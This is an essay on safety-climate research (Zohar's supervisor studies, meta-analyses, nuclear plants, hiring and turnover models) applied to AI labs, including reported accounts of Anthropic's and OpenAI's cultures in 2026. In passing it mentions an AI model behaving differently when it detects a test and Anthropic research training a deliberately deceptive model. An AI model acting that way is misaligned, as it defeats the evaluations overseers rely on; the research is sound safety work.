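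## What surveys and experiments show about leadership and safety

Psychologists who study workplace safety, unlike accident investigators, survey ordinary factories, hospitals and power stations, most of which never have a disaster. They check whether workplaces where managers seem to take safety seriously have fewer accidents. In a few experiments, they have also changed what managers do in some teams but not others. Those experiments are the best evidence on whether good leadership makes work safer or is just more common in workplaces that are already safe.

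### How researchers measure safety climate

The surveys measure safety climate, which is what employees believe their managers reward and expect, rather than the deeper assumptions of a safety culture. The psychologist Dov Zohar published an early and influential 40-item questionnaire in 1980, which he gave to workers at 20 industrial companies in Israel. A review by Griffin and Curcuruto quotes his definition of safety climate, which is roughly workers' overall picture of safety in their organisation.

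Zohar found that workers at the same company largely agreed with each other, so the scores described the company and not just each worker's temperament. Safety inspectors also tended to think better of the safety programmes at companies with higher scores. The two things that mattered most to a company's score were what workers thought of management's attitude to safety and how relevant they thought safety was to everyday production.

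In a later study, Zohar and Luria (2005) asked workers separately about top management and about their own supervisor. They asked, for example, whether top management considers safety when it sets the speed and schedule of production, and whether the supervisor insists on following safety rules when work falls behind. Both items concern a conflict between safety and the production schedule, because nearly every manager favours safety when it doesn't interfere with other goals. An AI lab could ask its staff whether their team leader insists on finishing a test even when it could delay a release.

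Some safety climate questionnaires include questions about other things. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, had four specialists check 29 questionnaires for such irrelevant items. Half of the questionnaires with irrelevant items asked how dangerous the job was. A firefighter can truthfully call her job dangerous and still trust her managers on safety. Since people in dangerous jobs are hurt more often, these items made safety climate look more closely linked to injuries than it is.

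### How closely climate and accidents go together

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies. It reports links as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. A negative correlation between safety climate and accidents means that workplaces with a better climate tend to have fewer accidents. Safe behaviour in this paper includes following procedures, wearing protective equipment, helping colleagues and reporting hazards.

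| | Safe behaviour | Accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| One employee's view of the safety climate | 0.49 (15,327 employees) | −0.14 (27,639 employees) |
| A group's shared view of the safety climate | 0.51 (598 groups) | −0.39 (421 groups) |
| Employees' view of their manager's leadership in general | 0.31 (3,537 employees) | −0.16 (1,585 employees) |

If 200 work groups were split in half by climate and again by accidents, and the two were unrelated, about 50 of the 100 groups with the better climate would also be in the half with fewer accidents. With a correlation of −0.39, the number would be about 63. With −0.14, the correlation for individual employees, it would be about 54. These figures assume that both measures follow a bell curve, which accidents don't really do, but they give a fair idea of the size of the link. A manager who knew only the climate scores would do better than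 chance at identifying the dangerous groups but would still be wrong about many of them.

The correlation is higher for groups partly for statistical reasons. Averaging a group's answers removes some individual quirks. Most employees also have no accident in a given year whatever the climate, while a group of 30 is more likely to have a few. Beus and colleagues think shared beliefs really have more influence than private ones, but concede that they can't rule out the statistical explanation.

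Climate is linked much more strongly to behaviour than to accidents, which makes sense because an accident also takes bad luck. It was also more closely linked to voluntary acts than to compulsory ones (0.59 against 0.48 for individual employees). Christian and colleagues count raising concerns, whistle-blowing and proposing changes as voluntary. The margins of error overlap, so the difference is uncertain. If it is real, climate matters most for acts that rules do least to secure, such as an engineer mentioning something odd that the tests required by a frontier safety framework don't cover.

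*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011), a larger analysis, combined 203 samples totaling 186,440 people. It compared the strains of a job, such as hazards and complexity, with what helps people cope, such as knowledge, autonomy and a supportive environment. The strain that mattered most varied by industry, but a supportive environment, which includes leadership and safety climate, was the coping factor that explained the most variation in outcomes in every industry. That consistency gives some reason to expect a similar pattern in industries the analysis didn't cover, although most of the studies were of physical work.

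None of this shows that managers' attitudes matter more than formal systems. At group level, Christian and colleagues found that accidents correlated about as strongly with employees' belief that management is committed to safety (−0.36) as with their opinion of the company's safety policies and procedures (−0.38). Both figures come from only three samples. The second is also based on opinions of the procedures, and an employee may think well of a procedure for investigating incidents mainly because managers act on the results.

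### Do injuries shape the climate?

In many studies, researchers survey employees once and compare their answers with injuries from the previous months or years. The injuries came first, so they may have caused the opinions. Someone who has seen a colleague break an arm may well conclude that management doesn't care about safety.

Beus and colleagues separated the studies by whether injuries or safety climate came first. At group level, past injuries correlated at −0.29 with later climate (10 samples, 251 groups), and climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries (11 samples, 448 groups). They call the difference very small, and with so few groups it could easily be due to chance. They conclude that injuries and climate influence each other.

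Surveys in which employees' opinion of management predicts later injuries may not show that the opinion affects those injuries. A plant with worn-out machinery will have injuries both this year and next. If this year's injuries lower employees' opinion of management, that opinion will predict next year's injuries even if it has no effect on them. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes a five-year study by Neal and Griffin that looked at the intermediate steps. Group climate predicted how motivated employees were to work safely, which in turn affected their behaviour, and behaviour predicted accidents the following year. Climate did not predict those accidents directly.

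The −0.24 correlation is also an average of very different results. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation in a given setting could lie between −0.65 and 0.18, so in some workplaces safety climate may not predict injuries. The prediction was also weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period, so a board that reads one staff survey a year may be relying on outdated results before the next one arrives.

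Employees' belief in management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries more dependably. The correlation was −0.30 (10 samples, 431 groups), and the range expected in any given setting was clearly negative. Employees' ratings of safety procedures had a correlation of 0.19 with later injuries, meaning that groups with better-rated procedures had more injuries, but this result came from only 96 groups and could be chance. These findings favour leadership over procedures more than those of Christian and colleagues do, and they have the advantage that employees were surveyed before the injuries happened. There is still too little evidence to settle which matters more.

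### Nuclear power stations

Most of this research measures injuries to individual workers, such as cuts and falls. BP's managers mistakenly treated such injuries as a guide to the risk of an explosion. A study by Morrow and colleagues is more relevant to catastrophic risk because it looked at how well whole plants ran. They surveyed staff at 97% of US nuclear power plants and received 2,876 responses from 63 sites, or about 46 per site. They describe their survey as measuring safety culture, but it asked about employees' perceptions, which are closer to safety climate.

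They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of performance, both for the same period and for a year later:

- Some were physical events, such as unplanned emergency shutdowns of a reactor, power lost through unexpected faults, and impurities in the plant's chemical systems.
- Others were the rates of human error and of industrial accidents.
- Several came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. They included how closely it was supervising the plant, how often inspectors traced a fault to a wider weakness in how people worked, and how many safety complaints it received about the plant.

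Morrow and colleagues found statistically significant correlations between survey scores and several of these measures. They had expected correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 in size. With 63 sites, a correlation normally has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed some real links of the expected size. It could also have found a false one, since about one of the 22 comparisons would be expected to look significant by chance even if none reflected a real link.

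Some of the measures aren't fully independent of the survey either. The researchers drew some of their questions from the NRC's inspection programme, and inspectors' judgements about wider weaknesses are partly judgements about culture. Employees who distrust their managers may also rate them poorly in the survey and complain to the regulator. An emergency shutdown doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a link between survey results and shutdowns would be stronger evidence than a link with complaints. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the industry's safety institute, both of which promote safety culture.

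Nuclear accidents are so rare that regulators watch smaller events for signs of decline. Morrow and colleagues had to do the same, because no site in their study had a meltdown. They showed that staff perceptions correlate with how well a plant is run, but any link to severe accidents is an assumption.

### How a company's priorities reach its teams

Zohar and Luria studied how top management's priorities relate to safety on the shop floor, where chief executives aren't present when someone decides whether to skip a check. In 401 work groups at 36 manufacturing plants, they measured how workers saw the priorities of top management and of their own supervisors, and outside observers rated how safely each group worked.

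Work groups generally had a better safety climate in plants where top management seemed to value safety. But once Zohar and Luria accounted for what workers thought their supervisor wanted, workers' views of top management did not help predict their behaviour. This suggests that a chief executive's commitment to safety has little effect on the work unless it changes what supervisors do.

Groups in the same plant still differed a good deal, and Zohar and Luria traced this to supervisors' discretion. Company rules require supervisors both to work safely and to meet the schedule, but seldom cover what to do when an order is late and a guard rail is missing. One supervisor may stop the job, while another tells the crew to be careful and keep working. After a few such decisions, each crew learns whether its supervisor puts safety or the schedule first.

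Groups differed less where the company had more formal procedures and where workers agreed about top management's priorities, both of which leave a supervisor less room to choose. These effects were smaller than the link between the company's climate and the group's, but they suggest that written rules can make safety depend less on who is in charge of a team. The rules don't ensure that teams work to a high standard, since all the teams in a rigid company can be careless.

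Supervisors differ in consistency as well. *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices* (Zohar and Luria, 2004) examined the routines that leaders of infantry units followed when safety was at stake. Units had a better climate when their leaders' routines gave safety a high priority. How simple the routines were, and how much they varied between situations, predicted how far the soldiers agreed about the climate. Soldiers presumably agree less when a leader enforces a rule one day and waives it the next.

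A company-wide average can hide a problem in one team. Suppose an AI lab's staff survey gives a reassuring result, but the 12 people who test models for dangerous capabilities believe their manager wants the models to pass quickly. Their answers would barely change an average of several thousand. To see the problem, the lab's directors would need that team's scores, and the team would need to trust that their answers were anonymous, which is hard to promise in a group of 12.

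### Changing what supervisors talk about

If supervisors are the link between a company's priorities and its workers, changing what supervisors do should change how safely people work. *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) tested this with groups that maintained heavy equipment. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers about recent conversations with their supervisor and counted how often safety came up. Each supervisor in the programme then got his own figures every week. The managers one level up got the same figures and used them to tell supervisors that safety was a high priority.

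Supervisors who received the reports talked about safety more, and their workers had fewer minor injuries, wore earplugs more often and rated the safety climate higher. These improvements lasted after the programme ended. Supervisors in a comparison group did not change. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) describes three more interventions of this type, after which workers' behaviour also improved.

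Zohar and Polachek (2014) later ran a stricter test, randomly assigning supervisors to receive feedback or none, with 14 work groups in each condition. Random assignment left only chance differences between the groups at the start, so the researchers could attribute later differences to the feedback with more confidence than a survey allows. Seven to nine workers for each supervisor reported what the supervisor had said in their most recent conversation. Supervisors in the feedback group then had two individual sessions over 12 weeks, which showed them how far their daily conversations combined safety and productivity.

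The researchers surveyed workers eight weeks before and eight weeks after this period. In the experimental groups, safety climate, safe behaviour, teamwork and workers' ratings of their workload all improved. Two safety experts also inspected the workplaces without knowing which groups had received feedback, and the scores they gave improved only in the groups that had. These scores are stronger evidence than the survey results, because the inspectors had no supervisor to please and no reason to favour either group.

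Workers in the control groups also reported safer behaviour, although their supervisors had received no feedback. In conference slides on the study, Zohar (2014) attributed this to the project's methodology. The researchers had questioned these workers about safety too, which may have made them more careful or may only have changed how they described themselves. The inspectors saw no improvement in those groups. A company that relied only on self-reports would have concluded that safety had improved in every group.

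The intervention was inexpensive. Graduate students gave the feedback, using bar graphs of data that undergraduates had collected. It added no safety rules, so the results support the view that the same rules have different effects depending on how supervisors treat them day to day. This is close to the comparison needed to test the claim about governance, in which the rules are similar on both sides and only practice differs.

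But the feedback was a formal procedure. Someone collected data on each supervisor and showed him the results, and in the 2002 study his manager saw them too. The supervisors kept their jobs, and nobody waited for their values to improve first. The experiments therefore arguably support Hopkins's view that structure creates culture. They suggest that a company can improve a team's climate by measuring what the supervisor does, as long as the people above him care about the results.

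Few other researchers have done similar experiments. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) refers to a handful of earlier intervention studies and lists eight, three of them by Zohar and his colleagues. Most of the eight aimed to change how supervisors deal with employees. Experimental evidence on what a chief executive or a board can do is much scarcer and less encouraging.

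### When senior managers visit the front line

Hospitals have widely adopted management by walking around, in which senior managers visit wards, watch people work and ask what needs fixing. It resembles the visible leadership that safety experts recommend. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested the practice through an 18-month programme at randomly chosen hospitals. Senior managers observed frontline staff in 56 work areas, asked for their ideas and worked with them to solve the problems they raised. According to Fierce Healthcare's *"Management By Walking Around" may hurt outcomes*, the researchers compared nurses' perceptions of improvement in those areas with those of nurses in 138 work areas at 48 other hospitals.

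On average, the programme lowered nurses' opinion of their hospital's record on improvement, relative to that of nurses in hospitals that did not run it.

Tucker and Singer found that, among the participating work areas, the ones that started with easy problems did better, probably because they solved more of them. Work areas did not benefit if they started with the problems they considered most valuable to solve. Results were also better where a senior manager was responsible for making sure that each problem was dealt with. Tucker and Singer concluded that managers' presence on the front line helped only if it led to problems being solved.

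The randomised comparison supports the average effect but doesn't test these explanations. The work areas chose their own approach, and those that picked easy problems may have been better run from the start. The outcome measure was nurses' opinions, so the visits may have made nurses more aware of faults without making care any worse. But a fall in staff opinion is itself a failure for leaders who are trying to earn their staff's trust.

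Disappointment is the most likely reason for the fall. A nurse who has never been asked about a broken supply system may assume the managers don't know about it. She can no longer assume that after she has explained it to the head of the hospital and seen nothing happen. Harvard School of Public Health's *'Management by Walking Around' programs in hospitals may do more harm* advises acting on known problems instead of generating large numbers of safety reports that nobody has the capacity to deal with.

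The advice to begin with easy problems is harder to apply at an AI lab. Fixing a slow approval form would show staff that speaking to managers gets results. But a lab's safety structures exist to catch harder problems, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. A lab that dealt only with easy problems could satisfy its staff while its product remained dangerous.

The experiments differ in too many ways to show that supervisors matter and senior managers don't. Zohar's supervisors got information about their own conduct and talked to the same workers every day, whereas the hospital managers collected information about other people's problems and visited only occasionally. In Zohar's 2002 study, the managers above the supervisors also helped by telling the supervisors that safety was a priority, and they had figures showing whether the supervisors had listened.

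### Rare disasters and unreported injuries

In the studies that Christian and colleagues combined, 92% of the measures of individual safety came from employees' own reports. People in a good mood may praise both their managers and their own behaviour, which would inflate the correlations. But the link between climate and accidents was somewhat stronger when the accident figures came from medical or official records than when employees reported them. At group level, the correlation was −0.42 for records and −0.21 for self-reports, although only two samples used self-reports. Exaggeration by employees therefore doesn't seem to explain the link.

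Official records may also be incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit which suggested that American employees may fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. This fear is probably most common where the safety climate is bad, so some of the worst workplaces may have excellent records. That would make climate look less important than it is and mislead any director who judged managers by their injury records.

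Published studies may also exaggerate links, because journals are more likely to accept studies that find them. Christian and colleagues included only published, peer-reviewed articles, while Beus and colleagues also searched for unpublished work. Before correction for imprecise measurement, Beus and colleagues found correlations of −0.26 and −0.22 between group climate and injuries, weaker than the −0.34 that Christian and colleagues found. The two teams also used different rules for including studies, so publication bias is only one possible reason for the gap. Of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues used, only 12 followed workplaces over time.

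This research is hard to apply to AI labs mainly because it covers a different kind of harm. Workers who skip earplugs risk their own hearing, supervisors can see who is wearing them, and minor injuries are common enough for researchers to count. Releasing a dangerous AI model could hurt people with no connection to the lab that tested it. Daily reminders from a supervisor could still affect whether staff run a test properly, but only if someone knows which test to run.

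To repeat Zohar's randomised study, an AI lab would also need a substitute for his inspectors. Outside researchers could check whether each team had run the tests its safety framework requires, recorded bad results as carefully as good ones and followed up anything odd. The lab would not tell these researchers which team leaders had received feedback.

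## Hiring, growth and turnover

Zohar's experiments changed how supervisors treated their existing staff. An AI lab that doubles in size in a year has another difficulty, because at least half of its staff are new and have never worked under its old habits. Who joins and who leaves can change its safety culture even when its leaders and rules stay the same.

### Why people in a company become alike

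The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that an organisation's character comes mainly from the people in it. In his theory, people apply to companies that seem to share their interests and values (attraction), companies choose the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave (attrition). The staff therefore become more alike over time. The founders start this cycle because their aims determine who finds the company attractive.

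Schneider argued against psychologists who explained behaviour at work mostly by people's circumstances. His theory also conflicts with Hopkins's view that structure creates culture. If Schneider is right, a new reporting line will have less effect than Hopkins expects while the same people hold the same jobs, and a company may have to change whom it hires before it can change how it works. The two views overlap, though, since rules on pay and promotion also affect who applies and who leaves.

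*Do People Make the Place?*, an early test of the theory, found only weak support for the idea that similar people choose the same employer. Its subjects received job offers from two organisations and accepted one. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but in none of the other needs measured. The test covered only attraction, and other research better supports the claim that an organisation's members become more alike. But the result suggests that a lab can't rely on its mission statement to attract the right applicants and has to select them.

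### How long founders' plans last

*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) examines founders' influence at 100 Silicon Valley technology companies, none more than about ten years old. About two-thirds of the founders could describe a model of the organisation they had in mind when they started. One founder rejected the idea of starting with a model, saying that a start-up should succeed first and create its own later.

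The founders' plans differed in why they expected employees to stay, whom they wanted to hire and how they meant to control the work. Most plans came close to one of four types:

| Model | Why employees stay | Whom the company hires | What controls the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with skills for a particular task | Colleagues |
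| Commitment | A family-like bond | People who share its values | Colleagues |
| Factory | Pay | People with skills for a particular task | Managers and procedures |

The founder's plan influenced which personnel policies a company later adopted and when. Baron and colleagues think early choices persist partly because personnel practices support each other, so changing one makes the others less useful. A company that spends heavily on training, for example, gains more from screening applicants carefully and keeping the people it trains.

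The Stanford researchers later followed 167 companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts*. Hsu, Baron and colleagues found in *When (Organizational) Change Hurts* that companies that altered the founder's plan for employment were three times more likely to fail than those that kept it. Replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider slowed stock price growth for a while but did not by itself significantly raise the risk of failure, Stanford GSB (2007) reports. The risk depended on whether the company kept the original plan under its new leader.

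This suggests that a lab's way of hiring and managing people can outlast its founders, which is encouraging, though less so if the lab started with the wrong plan. However, companies in trouble may be the most likely to change how they treat employees, so the change may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. Failure here means commercial failure, and a company can keep its founder's plan and prosper while being careless about safety.

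The original study has limits, most of which Baron and colleagues acknowledge. Founders recalled their intentions years later, employees may have experienced something different, and companies that had already failed were not there to interview. Only 17 of the 100 companies had 250 or more employees, so the study can't show what happens to a founder's plan when a company grows to several thousand people.

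### How growth dilutes a norm

In 1991 the organisation theorists Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll published a computer simulation of how a culture passes from one set of employees to the next. Each simulated employee had a score for how far they shared the culture that managers wanted. Recruits' starting scores depended on how carefully the company chose them. Managers and colleagues then influenced them, and people who fitted badly were more likely to leave. The average score generally settled at a stable level even as people came and went. A culture can therefore survive steady turnover, and how widely it is shared depends on hiring, socialisation (the process by which newcomers learn a company's norms) and departures.

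A much simpler calculation illustrates the same three processes. It is an illustration only, and its numbers do not come from any company. Suppose that a lab has 100 employees and 90 of them hold a norm, such as reporting an odd test result even when it may delay a release. During the year:

1. Ten people leave, nine of whom hold the norm. That leaves 81 holders and 9 others.
2. A fifth of those 9 adopt the norm from their colleagues, which raises the number of holders to 82.8 on average.
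3. The lab hires 10 people to replace the leavers and 10 more because it is growing by 10%. Only 40% of the recruits hold the norm, which adds 8 holders.

The lab now has 110 employees, of whom 90.8, or 83%, hold the norm. If it had doubled instead, it would have hired 110 people, and the share would have fallen to 63%. In general, let q be the share who hold the norm at the start, d the share of staff who leave, and g the rate of growth. Let m be the share of remaining non-holders who adopt the norm, and s the share of new hires who already hold it. Next year's share is then

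[(1 − d)(q + m(1 − q)) + (g + d)s] / (1 + g)

If growth and the other rates stay the same year after year, the share approaches a fixed level whatever it was at the start:

| Growth per year | Recruits who hold the norm | Share after one year | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 83% | 68% |
| 10% | 70% | 88% | 84% |
| 100% | 40% | 63% | 48% |
| 100% | 70% | 80% | 74% |

In the long run, a lab that doubles every year but hires carefully has a larger share of staff who hold the norm than a lab that grows slowly with lax hiring. In a year of rapid growth, better socialisation is a poor substitute for careful hiring. If half of the remaining staff who don't hold the norm adopted it, instead of a fifth, the doubling lab with lax hiring would end the year with 65% of staff holding it instead of 63%. The gain is small partly because the calculation assumes that recruits don't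 start learning the norm until their second year, but even the long-run share rises only from 48% to 57%.

The calculation treats m as fixed, which probably makes rapid growth look less harmful than it is. Newcomers learn a norm from people who hold it, and as those people become scarcer, newcomers learn more from each other. Carroll and Harrison's later simulation in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* made one employee's influence on another depend on how similar they were. If people listen most to those who resemble them, a large group of recruits from the same kind of company may keep the habits they brought.

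The calculation also assumes that people who hold the norm are as likely to leave as anyone else. Schneider would expect those who don't share it to leave first, which would strengthen the norm. But if a company starts to neglect safety, the staff who care most about it become the ones who don't fit, and by the same reasoning they would leave first. In an evenly split lab that grows by 10%, with the other rates unchanged, the share of staff who hold the norm after a year is 60% if all ten leavers reject it and 53% if all ten hold it.

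### Anthropic's path to 5,000 employees

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, often in senior positions, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. In Fortune's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part.

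Anthropic, which had a safety team before it had a product, attracted people who shared its founders' fears. Nolan reports that most early employees came from the community of AI safety researchers and policy experts. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and came to regard AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks.

Anthropic also screened applicants for their values. A Washington Post report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), describes a "culture interview" that applicants had to take even for back-office and policy jobs. The Post relied on an archived careers page from 2022 and the accounts of former employees. Employees often heard from Amodei through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole staff.

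*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) is a first-hand account of the company between October 2022 and May 2023, when Ivan Vendrov held a junior job there. A recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had done. He said yes, unsure whether the job offer depended on his answer. Such a question tests an applicant's values better than an interview does, because saying yes may cost a lot of money, but it is a weaker test if applicants think they have to agree.

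Even then, the staff did not all have the same motives. Vendrov recalls someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. Another time, after the company had brought in a sushi chef for the evening, a co-founder wrote to everyone that he would have preferred rice and beans. A small company can teach its norms through exchanges like these. Anthropic had about forty people in its office when Vendrov arrived, so a founder's remark could reach everyone and a newcomer could have lunch with much of the company. Vendrov wrote from memory and warns that his account doesn't describe Anthropic as a whole.

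Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety*. Writing in thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz cites the prospectus for a figure of about 5,300 on 30 September. If both figures are right, at least 62% of the staff in September had joined in the previous eight months. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median employee had been there about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He based this on the company's age and growth, so it is not independent confirmation.

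Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of its staff hold any particular norm, but the formula can show roughly how selective its hiring would have to be to maintain one. Suppose that 90% of staff held a norm in February, 10% of staff left by September, and a fifth of the remaining staff who didn't hold it adopted it. To keep the share at 90%, about 89% of new hires would have needed to hold the norm already. If 70% did, the share would have fallen to about 77%, and if 40% did, to about 58%.

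Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Mowshowitz, who talks to staff at several labs, writes in thezvi that Anthropic works hard at its safety culture and that the effort shows, especially among technical staff. But he has also met employees who believe that all the problems are ordinary ones and that Anthropic will muddle through because it has better operations than its competitors. Growth may have diluted the culture, or those employees may have learned overconfidence at Anthropic.

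Commercial pressure could also explain a decline, and it affects long-serving staff as well as recruits. Mrinank Sharma resigned in February, before most of the year's hiring. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes him on constant pressure within the organisation "to set aside what matters most". Anthropic could separate the two explanations by asking early and recent employees the same questions every few months. If the average score fell while early employees' scores stayed the same, the likely cause would be dilution by new hires. If early employees' scores fell too, the company would have a problem that better hiring could not solve.

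An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of AI systems that put safety and humans at the centre, and said it wanted AI companies to compete on safety. These statements describe the company's aims but don't address the former employees' point about growth. Amodei was more open about the difficulty on the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), he called the pull between safety and progress in AI one of the company's "central tensions".

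Anthropic's prospectus calls the company's culture one of its core advantages. It also warns that the company's corporate structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, The Straits Times reports. Investors may therefore worry that Anthropic will take its mission too seriously, which is nearly the opposite of the former employees' concern that it won't take the mission seriously enough.

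The stock market listing may also change who applies. A recruit in late 2026 joins one of the world's most valuable companies, rather than the small company with an uncertain future that a recruit joined in 2022. Applicants therefore have more reason to come for money or prestige, and interviewers have more difficulty identifying those who care about the mission. Kedrosky thinks earlier employees may also have obtained their stock at much lower prices than later ones, though he gives no figures. If he is right, a delay that lowered the share price could wipe out a newcomer's gains while leaving an early employee rich.

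### OpenAI and the people who left it

OpenAI has also grown fast. It had about 770 employees when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Bloomberg Opinion reports that by February 2026 OpenAI's workforce was about twice the size of Anthropic's. That would put it at around 4,000 employees and mean it had roughly doubled every year.

David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports, wrote when he resigned that after three and a half years he was among its longest-serving employees. Growth alone would explain much of this, so it isn't necessarily evidence that many people left. In a company that doubles its staff every year and never loses anyone, only about 9% of employees have been there that long.

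Departures have still probably affected OpenAI's culture more than one would expect from their number. In 2020, when the company was much smaller, a group of people who were unusually worried about safety left together and founded Anthropic. Some of the later resignations, including Robinson's, were also over safety. In Schneider's terms, attrition at OpenAI removed people who held the norm, and attraction then brought some of them to a competitor. Their convictions stayed in the industry, but OpenAI's board had fewer potential allies among the staff when it confronted Altman.

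Robinson also complained, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors without a meltdown. His essay is one person's recollection, and a company of thousands may employ such people he never met. But he led the drafting of OpenAI's current frontier safety framework, so any safety engineers from those industries should have been working with him, among others.

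Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed with Robinson's main point, that AI safety had not adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields. He thought practices that had worked a year earlier, for less capable models, were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. His answer partly defends OpenAI's past choices, but it also means that existing staff may lack skills the company now needs, however much they care about safety.

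### Whether shared belief narrows judgment

If growth dilutes a safety norm, a lab has good reason to hire people who already hold it. But interviewers looking for shared values, such as wanting safety to come first, can easily end up selecting for shared opinions on questions where careful people disagree, such as whether powerful AI is inevitable or which company is most fit to build it.

Anthropic staff seem to share not only values but also opinions that a person could reject while still putting safety first. A Washington Post report quoted by Slashdot lists beliefs that people inside the company treat as obvious: AI that supersedes humans is inevitable, the United States must limit China's AI development, and Anthropic's model Claude might be conscious.

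The belief that the technology is inevitable is the one that most directly affects whether a lab would ever stop. If somebody will build it anyway, a pause gives the lead to a less careful company, and a fast release can look like the safe choice. A former employee told the Post that people at Anthropic considered it responsible to acquire more power because they would use it responsibly. A lab whose staff reason this way could score very well on a safety survey and still give little support to a director who wanted to halt a release.

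The NDTV opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* warns of groupthink, the tendency of a close group to prefer agreement to criticism. Former employees told the columnist that Anthropic's view of existential risk was hard to contradict when talking with other staff. The columnist doubts that the seven founders who share control will check each other much, since they are close and each had a stake worth about $20 billion.

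Vendrov's experience is harder to interpret. He came to doubt that the company was doing what mattered, but he lost every argument about it and decided he needed to work harder and find better evidence. This may have happened because the company listened to doubts without ever questioning its premises, or because his colleagues had better arguments. He describes the leaders as very responsive to criticism.

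There is some evidence that Anthropic welcomed technical disagreement. In 2023 a Vox reporter watched Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, present a plan to train a deceptive model and test whether standard safety training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him not to assume that his hypothesis was true, and they discussed how the result might mislead them. People may behave better in front of a reporter, and the question did not threaten the company's reason for existing. Still, a founder could tell a researcher that the danger might be smaller than he thought, so the lab was open to at least some dissent.

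Shared belief also has commercial advantages, which give a lab another reason to select for it. Bloomberg Opinion attributes some of Anthropic's speed to its staff's devotion to the mission, and reports that the company said it launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026. The column adds that when Meta tried to recruit Anthropic's researchers, it assured them it would move away from releasing models for anyone to use and alter, which they considered dangerous. Staff with such convictions are harder for competitors to hire, so they would probably be slower to follow a chief executive to another company than OpenAI's employees were in 2023. But when staff agree this much, fewer of them are likely to object to a release.

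Hiring experienced safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power, as Robinson suggests, would be one way to keep the norm without narrowing the range of opinion. They have worked in places where safety concerns can stop production, and they have no particular reason to believe that superhuman AI is inevitable or that one lab should lead. But they might not get through a lab's interviews. One hiring manager at Anthropic described the culture interview to an unsuccessful candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", according to a screenshot that the Post reviewed. The manager may have been joking, but Anthropic could check its records to see how many applicants with a strong safety background it rejected because they didn't share its view of AI.

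## What leaders say, fund and reward

Whatever values recruits bring to a company, they soon learn what is expected of them by watching its leaders. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, first published in 1985, Edgar Schein described how leaders pass on their assumptions. He identified six things leaders do that shape a culture most directly, and called them primary embedding mechanisms.

| What leaders do | What staff at an AI lab might notice |
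|---|---|
| Pay regular attention to some things and measure them | Whether executives ask each week about failed safety tests or only about user numbers |
| React to crises | Whether an accident changes the company's plans or only its publicity |
| Allocate resources | Which teams get computing power when there isn't enough |
| Teach and set an example | Whether the chief executive follows the release process himself |
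| Give rewards and status | Whether finding a dangerous flaw helps anyone's career |
| Hire, promote and dismiss people | Who moves up after a disputed release |

Schein ranked organisational structure, formal procedures and statements of philosophy as secondary influences on culture. He thought they reinforce a culture only when they agree with what leaders do. He argued that they don't create the culture in a young company, but in a mature one they begin to constrain the new leaders who inherit them. This partly reconciles him with Hopkins, who thought structure creates culture and studied old companies such as BP. AI labs are young and fast-growing, so Schein would expect a trust or a safety committee to depend heavily on the current leaders, and to gain influence only if it lasts. His ranking comes from consulting and case studies rather than experiments.

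Staff have good reason to trust some of these signals more than others. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a signal is informative only if it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. A leader who cares little about safety can praise it in a speech as easily as one who cares a lot, but will find it harder to hold back a profitable model because the profit matters more to them.

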